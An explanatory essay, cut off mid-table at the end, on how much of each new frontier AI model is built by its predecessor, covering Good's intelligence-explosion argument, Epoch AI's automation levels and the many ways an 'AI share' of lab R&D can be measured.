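# How much of the next AI system is built by the current one, and when that would amount to an intelligence explosion

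## What does it mean for one AI system to build part of the next?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. A few companies, known in the field as laboratories, make these models. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Google DeepMind, xAI and a few others make their own. Each laboratory is nearly always working on a successor to its current model. Until about 2023, people did almost all of that work. They now give a growing share of it to their existing models, which write code, run experiments and analyse results for the model that will replace them.

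A better model can do more of the work on its successor, which may then arrive sooner or be more capable, and can in turn do more of the work on the model after it. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that such a loop could accelerate into an intelligence explosion, a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by AI improving AI. Whether today's loop is heading there depends a good deal on how much of the work existing models do and how long each cycle takes.

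### From a research question to a finished model

"AI research" here means all the work of developing AI systems, including engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI's staff considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, occur at every stage. The sequence below is therefore simplified, since in practice the steps overlap and repeat.

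Work on a new model starts with a question, such as whether a different network design, a new source of data or another training recipe would give a better model for the same computing power. People choose these questions. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what coding agents (models that write and run code on their own, sometimes for hours) produce, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Anthropic tested how well models can suggest the next step in research. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, beat the researcher 64% of the time, but the researcher had chosen poorly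 at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Researchers then test the idea at small scale, since a full-size attempt would cost far too much. In interviews with Epoch AI in 2024, they described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Anthropic tests each new model on a small version of that loop. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, so it rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so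 these results don't show that real training runs are now 52 times faster.

A model also needs material to learn from, much of which is text and code. The rest is increasingly training environments, which are software in which a model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and an automatic check scores the attempt. Existing models can write some of this material. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that when GPT-5 launched in 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck described a loop in which the previous model helps generate new training data for the next.

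Training uses very large numbers of chips at once, and laboratories write a lot of infrastructure code to keep the chips busy and recover from failures. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI presents this as an anecdote, but counting lines of code would miss this kind of change.

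Once the laboratory has enough ideas that work, it combines them in the main training run, in which the model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. Staff monitor the run and fix faults. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would usually take two to three days.

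Later training turns the result into a usable assistant or agent. The laboratory trains the model on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Scoring becomes hard once the model is better at the task than its supervisor. In April 2026 Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale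 models.

The last stage is evaluation, which tests what the new model can do. Models now do much of the grading. At Anthropic, for example, a Claude model judges whether a coding session succeeded, and the company's published success rates for successive models are based on those judgments. Such rates are a weak measure when the judge comes from the same family as the models it grades, whichever laboratory reports them.

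### Tool, supervised worker, sole designer

The cases above differ in how much they leave to people, and public discussion tends to run them together.

An engineer who asks a chatbot for a few lines of code and pastes them into a file is using a tool, and laboratories have worked this way for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

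In supervised work on whole tasks, a person states the goal, the model finds the method and carries it out, and the person corrects and approves the work. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When Anthropic said the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, it was also referring to this kind of work.

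The word "leads" comes from Epoch AI, whose scale of automation levels defines the boundary more exactly. At AL0 people do not use AI for the task, and at AL1 it is an occasional convenience. At AL2 AI "assists" by speeding up parts of a task that a person mostly drives. At AL3 it "collaborates" by doing large chunks under close direction, while the person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At AL4 it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request, under a person's supervision. At AL5 it works autonomously, with little or no human involvement. Epoch admits that its own ratings are quite subjective. Each rating also applies to only one task, so a laboratory could reach AL5 in monitoring training runs while people still decided what to train and why.

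An AI that designs its successor alone would have to take over those decisions as well. No laboratory claims to have such an AI, and Anthropic says "We are not there yet". At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that this system could set its own research questions and would need less human input, though OpenAI aims for it to work under human supervision. Elon Musk came closest to such a claim in March 2026, when he said that at xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", but the Los Angeles Times also reports his clarification that the process was not yet fully automated.

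The phrase "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. Everyone who uses it means that what models can do feeds back into making better models, but people disagree about what kind of feedback qualifies, as two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, explain in a note. Musk and the researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the phrase to any such feedback. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's piece, reserve it for full autonomy. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) also quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds. Recursive self-improvement is already happening in the widest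 sense, AI contributing to the improvement of AI, but nowhere in the maximalist sense, so readers learn little from a headline that uses the phrase without specifying the sense.

### Good's argument and the gradual version

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (sometimes dated 1966). It goes as follows.

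1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far outdo the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

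The third step follows easily from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Suppose each machine does design a better one, but the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. The machines keep improving forever, but never become more than about 21% better than the original. To reach an explosion, Good needs a further premise about the size of the gains. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied one, the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This empirical claim may be false. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names two ways it could fail. New ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the work may stall for lack of something that intelligence does not provide, such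 as computing power for experiments.

Good's argument also begins with a machine that nobody has. In "AIs accelerating AI research", a GPT-4-era post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, described how acceleration could start without a superintelligence. Researchers delegate a small fraction of the work to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers delegate more, and the following generation gets a bigger boost. If enough rounds go by without a fundamental obstacle, AI systems end up doing all the work, and Good's end state arrives after a long stretch of acceleration. Cotra contrasted this with the usual account, which she found too all-or-nothing. In that account, people do all the research and progress is fairly predictable until a superintelligence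 arrives, takes over all the research, and compresses years of progress into weeks or days.

Cotra's evidence was thin when she wrote. A few researchers she knew said that models made them more productive, and one had put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. The delegation she described has since happened on a large scale, as the examples from Anthropic and OpenAI show. Acceleration is a separate question. Her version still needs something like Chalmers's premise, because each round has to give a bigger boost than the one before, and she left open how much of the acceleration would come before full automation and how much after. Her version does change what an observer should look for, which is a quantity that may already be changing rather than the particular machine that Good described.

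### What goes round the loop

To follow it, one needs some way of saying that a successor is better, and what made it so.

The first can be measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI gives each model by combining its results on many benchmarks (standard tests). A combined score stays useful longer than a single benchmark, which models can quickly master. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, after which the test could no longer distinguish good models from better ones. But the ECI is still built from tests, and a model may improve more on tests than at the messy work of a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calculations and acknowledge that it has flaws.

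A model's capability comes largely from the computing power, or compute, used to train it and from algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles if researchers find a way to reach the same level with half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and efficiency may have grown at a different rate for frontier models. AI can already work directly on improving algorithmic efficiency. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better algorithms, including some for training the models it runs on.

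Finding such improvements takes people, AI systems and research compute, which is the computing power used for experiments rather than for the final training run or serving users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product. An AI that thinks of experiments ten times as fast is of limited help if no chips are free to run them.

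The loop can now be put in one sentence. Capable models help to raise algorithmic efficiency, and higher algorithmic efficiency gives more capable models.

### The share and the generation time

The share, s, is the fraction of the work on the successor that existing AI systems perform. The generation time, T, is the time from one system to the successor it helped build. Cotra's story requires s to rise, and how fast it unfolds depends on T.

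AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. If AI does nine tenths of the hours instantly, but people take as long as ever to do the remaining tenth, the whole job goes only ten times faster. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. AI's share can also rise because it does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work raises AI's share but doesn't make the next model arrive four years sooner.

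The generation time can also mislead, because a laboratory can shorten it by releasing smaller improvements more often. Suppose each yearly model is 50% better than the last on some measure of capability. Four quarterly models, each about 11% better than the last, would reach the same level by the same date, so progress would be no faster. If each quarterly model were 50% better, capability would multiply by about five in a year.

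## A fraction of what?

The ratings behind Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its model research also give a lower figure and a higher one, so writers can choose which to quote. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Claude did none of the work fully autonomously and either collaborated on or led more than 90% of it. Campbell (2026) put the 26% figure in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and Mint opened with it too.

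Those figures differ because each uses a different threshold for automation. Shares can differ just as widely because of the denominator, which could be lines of code, tasks, hours, dollars, technical advances or progress itself. The same AI doing the same work would have a different share under each.

### An invented project

Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether a new training method works. The numbers are invented. Without AI, the project takes people 1,000 hours. With AI, the work divides as follows.

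| Part of the work | Hours without AI | Part that AI does | Hours that AI replaces | Hours left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 80% | 480 | 120 |
| Running experiments | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Analysis | 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 |
| Choosing directions | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Whole project | 1,000 | | 627.5 | 372.5 |

### Code, tasks and hours

AI builds 80% of this project, measured by lines of code. Code is easy to count, and Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* offers a reason to count it, which is that much of AI research comes down to software engineering.

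But 400 of the 1,000 hours go on something other than coding. Lines also vary in value, and in a line count, a thousand lines of routine tests count a hundred times as much as a ten-line change that makes training faster. AI also increases the total number of lines. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that merged lines of code per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If the engineers had kept typing as many lines as before and AI had written all the extra ones, AI's share would be seven eighths, or 88%, even though it had taken over none of the old work. A reported code share, such as Alphabet's statement that AI generates half of Google's new code, is therefore a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which cites the Google figure, adds that people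 and AI often write parts of the same output, so a company may need special systems to track who wrote what.

Counting tasks includes the rest of the project. If the four parts in the table count equally, AI's average share is 41%. If a task counts as automated once AI does at least half of it, the share is 50%, because two of the four, coding and running experiments, qualify. If a task counts only when no human takes part, the share is zero. That standard suits the question of whether AI could build a successor alone, but it doesn't measure speed, since the share is zero even though people's hours have already fallen by nearly two thirds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* made a related objection that the argument in an Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

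The result also depends on how finely the work is divided. If coding is split into writing code and debugging it, with AI doing 80% of each, the average rises from 41% to 49%, even though AI is doing no more of the work. When Epoch AI's staff drew up their list of more than sixty tasks, they split a task wherever they expected AI to take over the parts at very different times. They also made finer divisions among tasks that call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about those. This is sensible for forecasting, but in an unweighted count it can give such decisions more weight than their share of the working hours.

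Hours avoid this problem, because splitting a 600-hour task in two still leaves 600 hours. The hours have to be counted at pre-AI speed, meaning the time people would have needed without AI. Suppose the AI does its part of the project in 30 hours of running time. Its share of the hours actually worked would be 30 out of 402.5, or about 7%, and a faster AI's share would be even smaller. At pre-AI speed, its share is 627.5 out of 1,000 hours, or about 63%.

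Nobody can observe pre-AI hours directly, so someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken to do work that no person did. Screen-logging software records only the time researchers spend now, and Chan and colleagues point out that it also misses mental effort and thinking away from the desk.

Counting hours also gives an hour of fixing a script the same weight as an hour of deciding what to study, even though a bad decision can waste the other 950 hours. If each hour of choosing directions counts as ten, those 50 hours become 500 and the project total becomes 1,450. AI accounts for 650 of them, so its share drops to 45%. With a weight of 100, it drops to 11%. There is no agreed weight, and people who think research taste is the scarce ingredient will choose a high one.

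### Money, ideas and progress

Accountants would measure the share by spending. Suppose staff time costs $37,250, at $100 an hour, and running the AI costs $3,000. AI then accounts for about 7% of the total, leaving aside the chips for the experiments. If the price of running the AI halves, its share falls to about 4% for the same work. A reader's comment on the newsletter Import AI argues that once AI can provide a service entirely, the price should fall to little more than the cost of the computing, and that service's share of the economy should collapse. A low share of spending can therefore mean that AI does little or that it does a great deal cheaply.

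Chan and colleagues propose a broader spending measure, the capital share, which is the percentage of a laboratory's research and development spending that goes to compute. It should rise as AI takes over work from salaried staff. They warn that it also rises when a laboratory trains bigger models, pays more for chips or wastes them.

Another approach is to measure the share of technical advances that AI originated. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish this share, and it comes closer than code or hours to measuring what makes the next model better. In the invented project, though, the same table of hours is consistent with a share of zero, if a researcher thought of the new training method, or 100%, if a model proposed it. Real cases are often mixed. Anthropic's agents, for example, designed every experiment in a study of weak supervision, but people had picked the problem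 and written the scoring rubric.

Advances also differ greatly in size. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, while some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. If a laboratory's AI found fifty small kernel improvements and its staff found one much better training method, the laboratory could truthfully report that AI produced 98% of its advances.

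The remaining candidate is contribution to progress, meaning how much the laboratory would lose if it had no AI but everything else stayed the same. In the project, people still work 372.5 hours. If the AI's part takes no time, the project goes 2.7 times as fast as it would without AI, so over a year the same staff would finish 63% less without it. This matches the AI's share by hours only because the calculation assumes that its work takes none of people's time. If they need 200 hours to check it, they work 572.5 hours and the project goes 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. AI's contribution falls to 43%, while its share by hours stays at 63%. Checking on this scale is plausible, given the trouble that Anthropic's staff have had keeping up with code review.

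The same conversion works for any uplift. If AI makes people u times as productive, they would lose 1 − 1/u of their output without it. Anthropic's staff put their uplift from Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 times, which would make AI's share of their output 75%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times, which would make AI's share 35%. Both estimates are for staff output, and the effect on progress is probably smaller because experiments still have to wait for chips.

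Contribution is the share that matters for whether successors will arrive sooner. It is also the hardest to measure, because no laboratory can run the same year twice, once with AI and once without. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and says that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. The blog post *Four views of AI automation* compares the model, the researcher, the laboratory and the economy as units of measurement. It favours the laboratory, because each improvement in a laboratory's productivity helps it make the next one. It lists no public studies at the laboratory level.

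### Why the shares can add up to more than one

Without AI, the laboratory in the invented project would lose 63% of its output. Without people, it would lose all of it, because nobody would make most of the decisions about direction and no project would get finished. It would also lose all of its output without chips. Measured this way, the contributions of AI, people and chips add up to 263%.

The sum is correct. Most of the output needs all of these inputs at once, so removing any one of them eliminates that output, and each input gets credit for it. Economists call this "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The comment on Import AI suggests that this idea fits AI and work better than Amdahl's law does, since Amdahl's law usually assumes a fixed division into tasks.

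Chan and colleagues cite an example from the history of AI, comparing transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs with a training budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with a budget thirty times larger. How much credit the design deserves therefore depends on the laboratory's compute, and the value of extra compute likewise depends on the design.

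In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in game theory that makes such credits add up to 100%. The rule adds the inputs in every possible order and gives each one the average of what it adds to output. If the chips stay in place and output is measured in projects per 1,000 hours of staff time, people alone finish 1 project, AI alone finishes none, and together they finish 2.7. AI adds nothing if it comes first and 1.7 if it comes second, an average of 0.85, or about 31% of the total. People get the other 69%. This is a reasonable way to divide a bonus, but a laboratory can't tell from the 31% how much longer the project would take without AI.

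Economists more often ask about small changes. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard result that if a laboratory spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, an input's share of spending equals its marginal effect on research effort. If an input takes 7% of the budget, buying 1% more of it raises research effort by about 0.07%. This holds because the last dollar spent on each input must buy the same amount of research; otherwise the laboratory could get more research by moving money between inputs. If doubling every input doubles research effort, these marginal shares add up to one.

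In the invented project, AI's marginal share could thus be 7% while its removal share is 63%, just as a household can spend little on water and be unable to live without it. Equations for the growth of AI use a marginal share as an exponent, so substituting a code share or a removal share would give the wrong answer. Laboratories may also spend inefficiently, in which case the spending share shows only what they believe each input is worth.

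Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on running AI for their own research, but they suspect it is still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### The list of tasks keeps changing

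When AI makes a task easy, people ask for more of it. Suppose the project team now asks for extra tests, charts and dashboards that would have taken people 500 hours, and AI does all of that work. AI's share of the work, measured in pre-AI hours, rises from 63% to 75%. But people still work 372.5 hours, and the result arrives no sooner.

The additional work may be worth something, since more tests catch more errors. But if the laboratory would never have paid people for those 500 hours, counting the work as 500 hours overstates its value. A share measured in hours or lines of code may therefore be rising because AI is doing more work that wasn't worth doing before, and we can't tell from the share alone whether this is the reason or AI is taking over work that mattered all along.

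AI also creates work for people. If the 200 hours of checking count as part of the project, the total becomes 1,200 hours and AI's share falls to 52%. Chan and colleagues note that staff surveys tend to miss new tasks like this, such as reading AI logs. Surveys can also understate AI's contribution, because researchers may stop reporting the time AI saves on a task once they no longer consider that task part of their job.

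Other tasks may disappear. Epoch AI's example is the memo summarizing a project's main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can pass results to each other in other ways. Its staff also concede that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case their list of tasks wouldn't capture that progress at all. *Four views of AI automation* predicts something similar, because reinforcement learning on new tasks can produce activities that no person has ever performed.

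Statisticians who measure inflation have long had the same problem with their basket of goods. A fixed basket allows comparison over time but goes out of date, and updating it each year slightly changes what is being measured. Anthropic's index uses a recent basket. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels, 378 of them at the finest, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those records already include any tasks that had become worth doing by July because of AI. A task list from 2023 could well give a different share for the same month. If a laboratory published both shares, outsiders could see how much of the rise comes from new work.

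### Compute and compilers

Building a successor takes hardware as well as people and AI models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Most of the rest paid for hardware, so the capital share was already high before coding agents did much of the work. Treating the capital share as the share "built by AI" would therefore count spending on chips as research done by AI.

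The same question applies to older software. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into the numerical instructions a chip carries out. Programmers once wrote those instructions directly, or in assembly language, a notation that matches them almost one for one. IBM released its FORTRAN compiler in 1957, and people at the time called the technique "automatic programming". If we count machine instructions, compilers have written nearly all the world's software for decades, including the software that trains AI models.

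The 1,000 hours in the example are the time the project would take with a compiler but without AI. Suppose coding without a compiler would take twenty times as long, which is again an invented number. The project would then need 12,400 hours with neither a compiler nor AI. Measured against that baseline, the compiler does 92% of the work, AI does 5% and people do 3%. AI's share has fallen from 63% to 5%, though it does the same work as before. A share "built by AI" is therefore always a share of the work that remains after some earlier set of tools, and anyone who publishes one should name those tools.

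In this example the compiler also speeds up the project by a factor of 12, compared with 2.7 for AI, yet nobody spoke of an explosion. Compilers even help produce their own successors, since programmers often use the old version of a compiler to translate the new one. Cunningham and colleagues remark that if recursive self-improvement only means that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology in human history. A better compiler produces better machine code, but it takes over no more of the job of designing the next compiler, so the speed-up came only once and people still did the remaining work.

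Chan and colleagues draw a hopeful analogy between AI research and high-level programming languages, which let people build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. On that view, coding agents add another layer of translation, from English into code. The analogy holds for an agent that only carries out detailed instructions, but not for one that decides which experiment to run next, because compilers have never chosen what to write. In the invented project, AI does 80% of the coding and 5% of the work of choosing directions. A further rise in its share of coding would look much like what compilers did, while a rise in its share of choosing directions would have no precedent among earlier programming tools.

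## How can the share be measured?

Forecasters have mostly judged how close AI is to doing AI research from easily available figures. Some extend the growth of training compute to the level at which they guess a model could replace a researcher. Others extend METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled humans. Epoch AI objects that such figures leave out much of the job. A benchmark can test whether a model can fine-tune a small GPT-2, but it is much harder to test whether a model can coordinate five projects and a million lines of code when nobody has defined success.

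A test result also shows only what a model could do, while the share depends on how much work people at a laboratory actually give it. Measuring that requires information from inside the laboratory, or at least an informed guess.

### Rating a list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks using O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs. Its entry for computer research scientists begins with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost anything an AI engineer does. In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI therefore used a literature review and brainstorming to draw up a more detailed list of tasks at frontier laboratories. The list represents their own views, not Epoch AI's.

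The list's six groups divide into subgroups, and these into more than sixty tasks. The group "run", for example, has three subgroups. The first covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, catching problems and getting runs back on course. The second covers keeping large clusters of chips working and in use, and the third covers keeping the service that customers use stable. A rater places every task on the scale from AL0 to AL5. The table below applies the levels to an invented case, monitoring a training run.

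| Level | Wording of the scale | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | "Not used, AI adds nothing" | An engineer watches the graphs |
| AL1 | "Marginal, occasionally convenient" | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | "Assists"; a person mostly drives | AI summarises the logs, and the engineer finds and fixes the faults |
| AL3 | "Collaborates"; large chunks under close direction | The engineer points to a fault, AI investigates and drafts a fix, and the engineer decides |
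| AL4 | "Leads"; most of the task from a high-level request | AI finds faults and prepares fixes, and the engineer approves them |
| AL5 | "Autonomous, end to end" | AI keeps the run healthy, with little or no human involvement |

The figure that made headlines depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 is drawn, and people can easily disagree about that. In the illustration, the rating depends on who notices the fault and how closely the engineer directs the repair. If the engineer spots half the faults and AI spots the rest, two careful raters could give the same week different scores. The paper suggests that internal benchmarks could eventually replace this kind of judgment.

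Someone also has to combine the sixty ratings into one number. The post proposes tracking the fraction of tasks that AI has taken over, but it doesn't set weights for the tasks. The next table shows how much the weights can change the result. All its numbers are invented, and each group has a single rating to keep the arithmetic short.

| Group | Rating | Equal weights | Weights by hours | Weights by importance |
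|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 1 | 1/6 | 5% | 50% |
| Design | 2 | 1/6 | 10% | 20% |
| Build | 4 | 1/6 | 50% | 10% |
| Run | 3 | 1/6 | 15% | 10% |
| Analyse | 3 | 1/6 | 15% | 5% |
| Communicate | 4 | 1/6 | 5% | 5% |
| **Share at AL4 or above** | | **33%** | **55%** | **15%** |
| **Share at AL3 or above** | | **67%** | **85%** | **30%** |

The same ratings can give a share anywhere from 15% to 85%, depending on the threshold. Averaging the levels would avoid having to choose one, but an average of 2.5 could mean that AI helps moderately with every task, or that it does half the tasks alone and has no part in the other half. Denain, Kwon and Ho also point out that a forecaster would need to know which tasks AI must take over before an intelligence explosion could start, and nobody does.

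Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes an index that applies the same scale from inside a lab. According to Mint, the company worked from internal records, including Slack messages and other documentation. These records are better evidence than an outsider's impression of how a laboratory works, but they miss work that leaves no trace. If two researchers decide over lunch to drop a project, there may be no record to sample. People still make most of the decisions about what to pursue, so an index built from records could understate the human part.

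### What a laboratory could log

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that a laboratory could collect as it works. Some concern how well people oversee AI. Of those that bear on the share, the closest to daily work is how researchers spend their time. Software on each researcher's computer would use AI to sort what is on the screen into categories, such as debugging code, designing experiments, prompting a coding assistant or reviewing its output. The laboratory would then report the mean and median percentage of time in each category. If researchers moved from doing the work themselves to directing and checking AI, Chan and colleagues would count that as strong evidence of automation.

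Those percentages don't directly give AI's share of the work. In the invented project of the previous section, people worked 372.5 hours with AI's help and another 200 hours checking its output. Time-tracking software would show staff spending 35% of their time on checking, 21% on coding, 18% on analysis, 17% on running experiments and 8% on choosing directions. AI's share of the work was 63% before counting the checking, but it can't be calculated from these percentages. They would be exactly the same if AI did twice as much work and people checked half as large a fraction of it. How staff divide their time can also change because the company has changed its priorities.

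Spending figures are easier to collect, because laboratories already track research spending for budgets and taxes. The capital share, the percentage of that spending that goes to compute, therefore needs no new records. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million on salaries and $600 million on compute, for a capital share of 67%. If AI takes over a third of the paid work and the salary bill falls to $200 million, the capital share rises to 75%. If instead the price of compute rises by half and nothing else changes, the laboratory spends $900 million on compute, and the capital share also rises to 75%. An outsider who knows only the capital share can't tell whether AI took over work or compute became more expensive.

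The ratio also leaves out human labour outside the laboratory. Chips count as capital, but their price includes the wages of the engineers who designed them and the workers who made them, so a laboratory could have a capital share near 100% and still depend on a lot of human labour. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version, the network-adjusted capital share, which would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

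It would be more informative for the laboratory to report how much computing power goes to training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers, and internal inference (running models for its own staff). If internal inference grows faster than the computing power used to serve customers, AI is probably doing more of the research, and the company isn't just getting bigger. The measure can still mislead, because a new model that does the same work with half the computing power would halve internal inference even though people would be doing no more of the work. A rush of new customers would also lower the ratio of internal inference to customer use.

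At least one laboratory seems able to produce such a breakdown. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. To calculate the second percentage, the company must have some way of separating AI-driven computing jobs from the rest.

Headcount is even easier to measure but a worse guide, because it would fall late, if at all, as AI replaced researchers. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive as long as some of the work still needs people. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

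Laboratories can also survey their staff. Chan and colleagues suggest asking how many hours AI saves on each kind of task and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Anthropic has already asked its staff a similar question about Claude Opus 4.5. Surveys cost little and can compare teams, such as safety researchers and those who train the models. But the answers are subjective and change over time. People may overrate a tool while it is new and later underrate it because they have come to expect more.

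The approval process for the highest-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, could include a short questionnaire about AI's role. The questions would cover whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, recommended a choice that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a risk that changed the decision. This is the most useful of the proposals for anyone who gives heavy weight to choosing directions, since measures of code and hours barely capture that work. It is also among the hardest to get honest answers to, because researchers may not like to admit how much they relied on AI and companies will regard the results as very sensitive.

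A list of permissions would also show which actions AI is formally allowed to take without human approval, such as changing production code or launching a training run. But even if the list requires a person to approve every change, that person might click "yes" without reading.

Because of Amdahl's law, even perfect data of this kind could show high automation without a matching acceleration if the pace still depended on people setting the research direction. If AI later learned to do that last task, progress might speed up dramatically, but the metrics would barely move. Chan and colleagues also describe many of their metrics as lagging indicators, which measure automation after it has happened.

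### What economists want laboratories to publish

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation for AI progress and ask what data would fill it in. Their equation needs the growth of research effort, which combines people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. A laboratory can't add these up directly, since one is in people and the others are in chips. But if it spends its budget efficiently, spending shares can serve as the weights, for the reason given in the previous section:

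growth of research effort = sum over inputs of (share of spending × growth of the input).

In one year, a hypothetical laboratory doubles its staff, triples its compute for experiments and runs ten times as much AI for research. Staff account for 30% of spending. If running AI accounts for 1% and experiments for 69%, research effort grows by a factor of 2^0.30 × 3^0.69 × 10^0.01, or about 2.7. If running AI accounts for 20% and experiments for 50%, the factor is about 3.4. Without data on AI's share of spending, outsiders can't tell which figure is closer for any real laboratory. This missing data is the largest gap in the table below, and probably the easiest for a laboratory to fill.

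| Quantity | What is public | What the economists ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Total headcount, roughly | Numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
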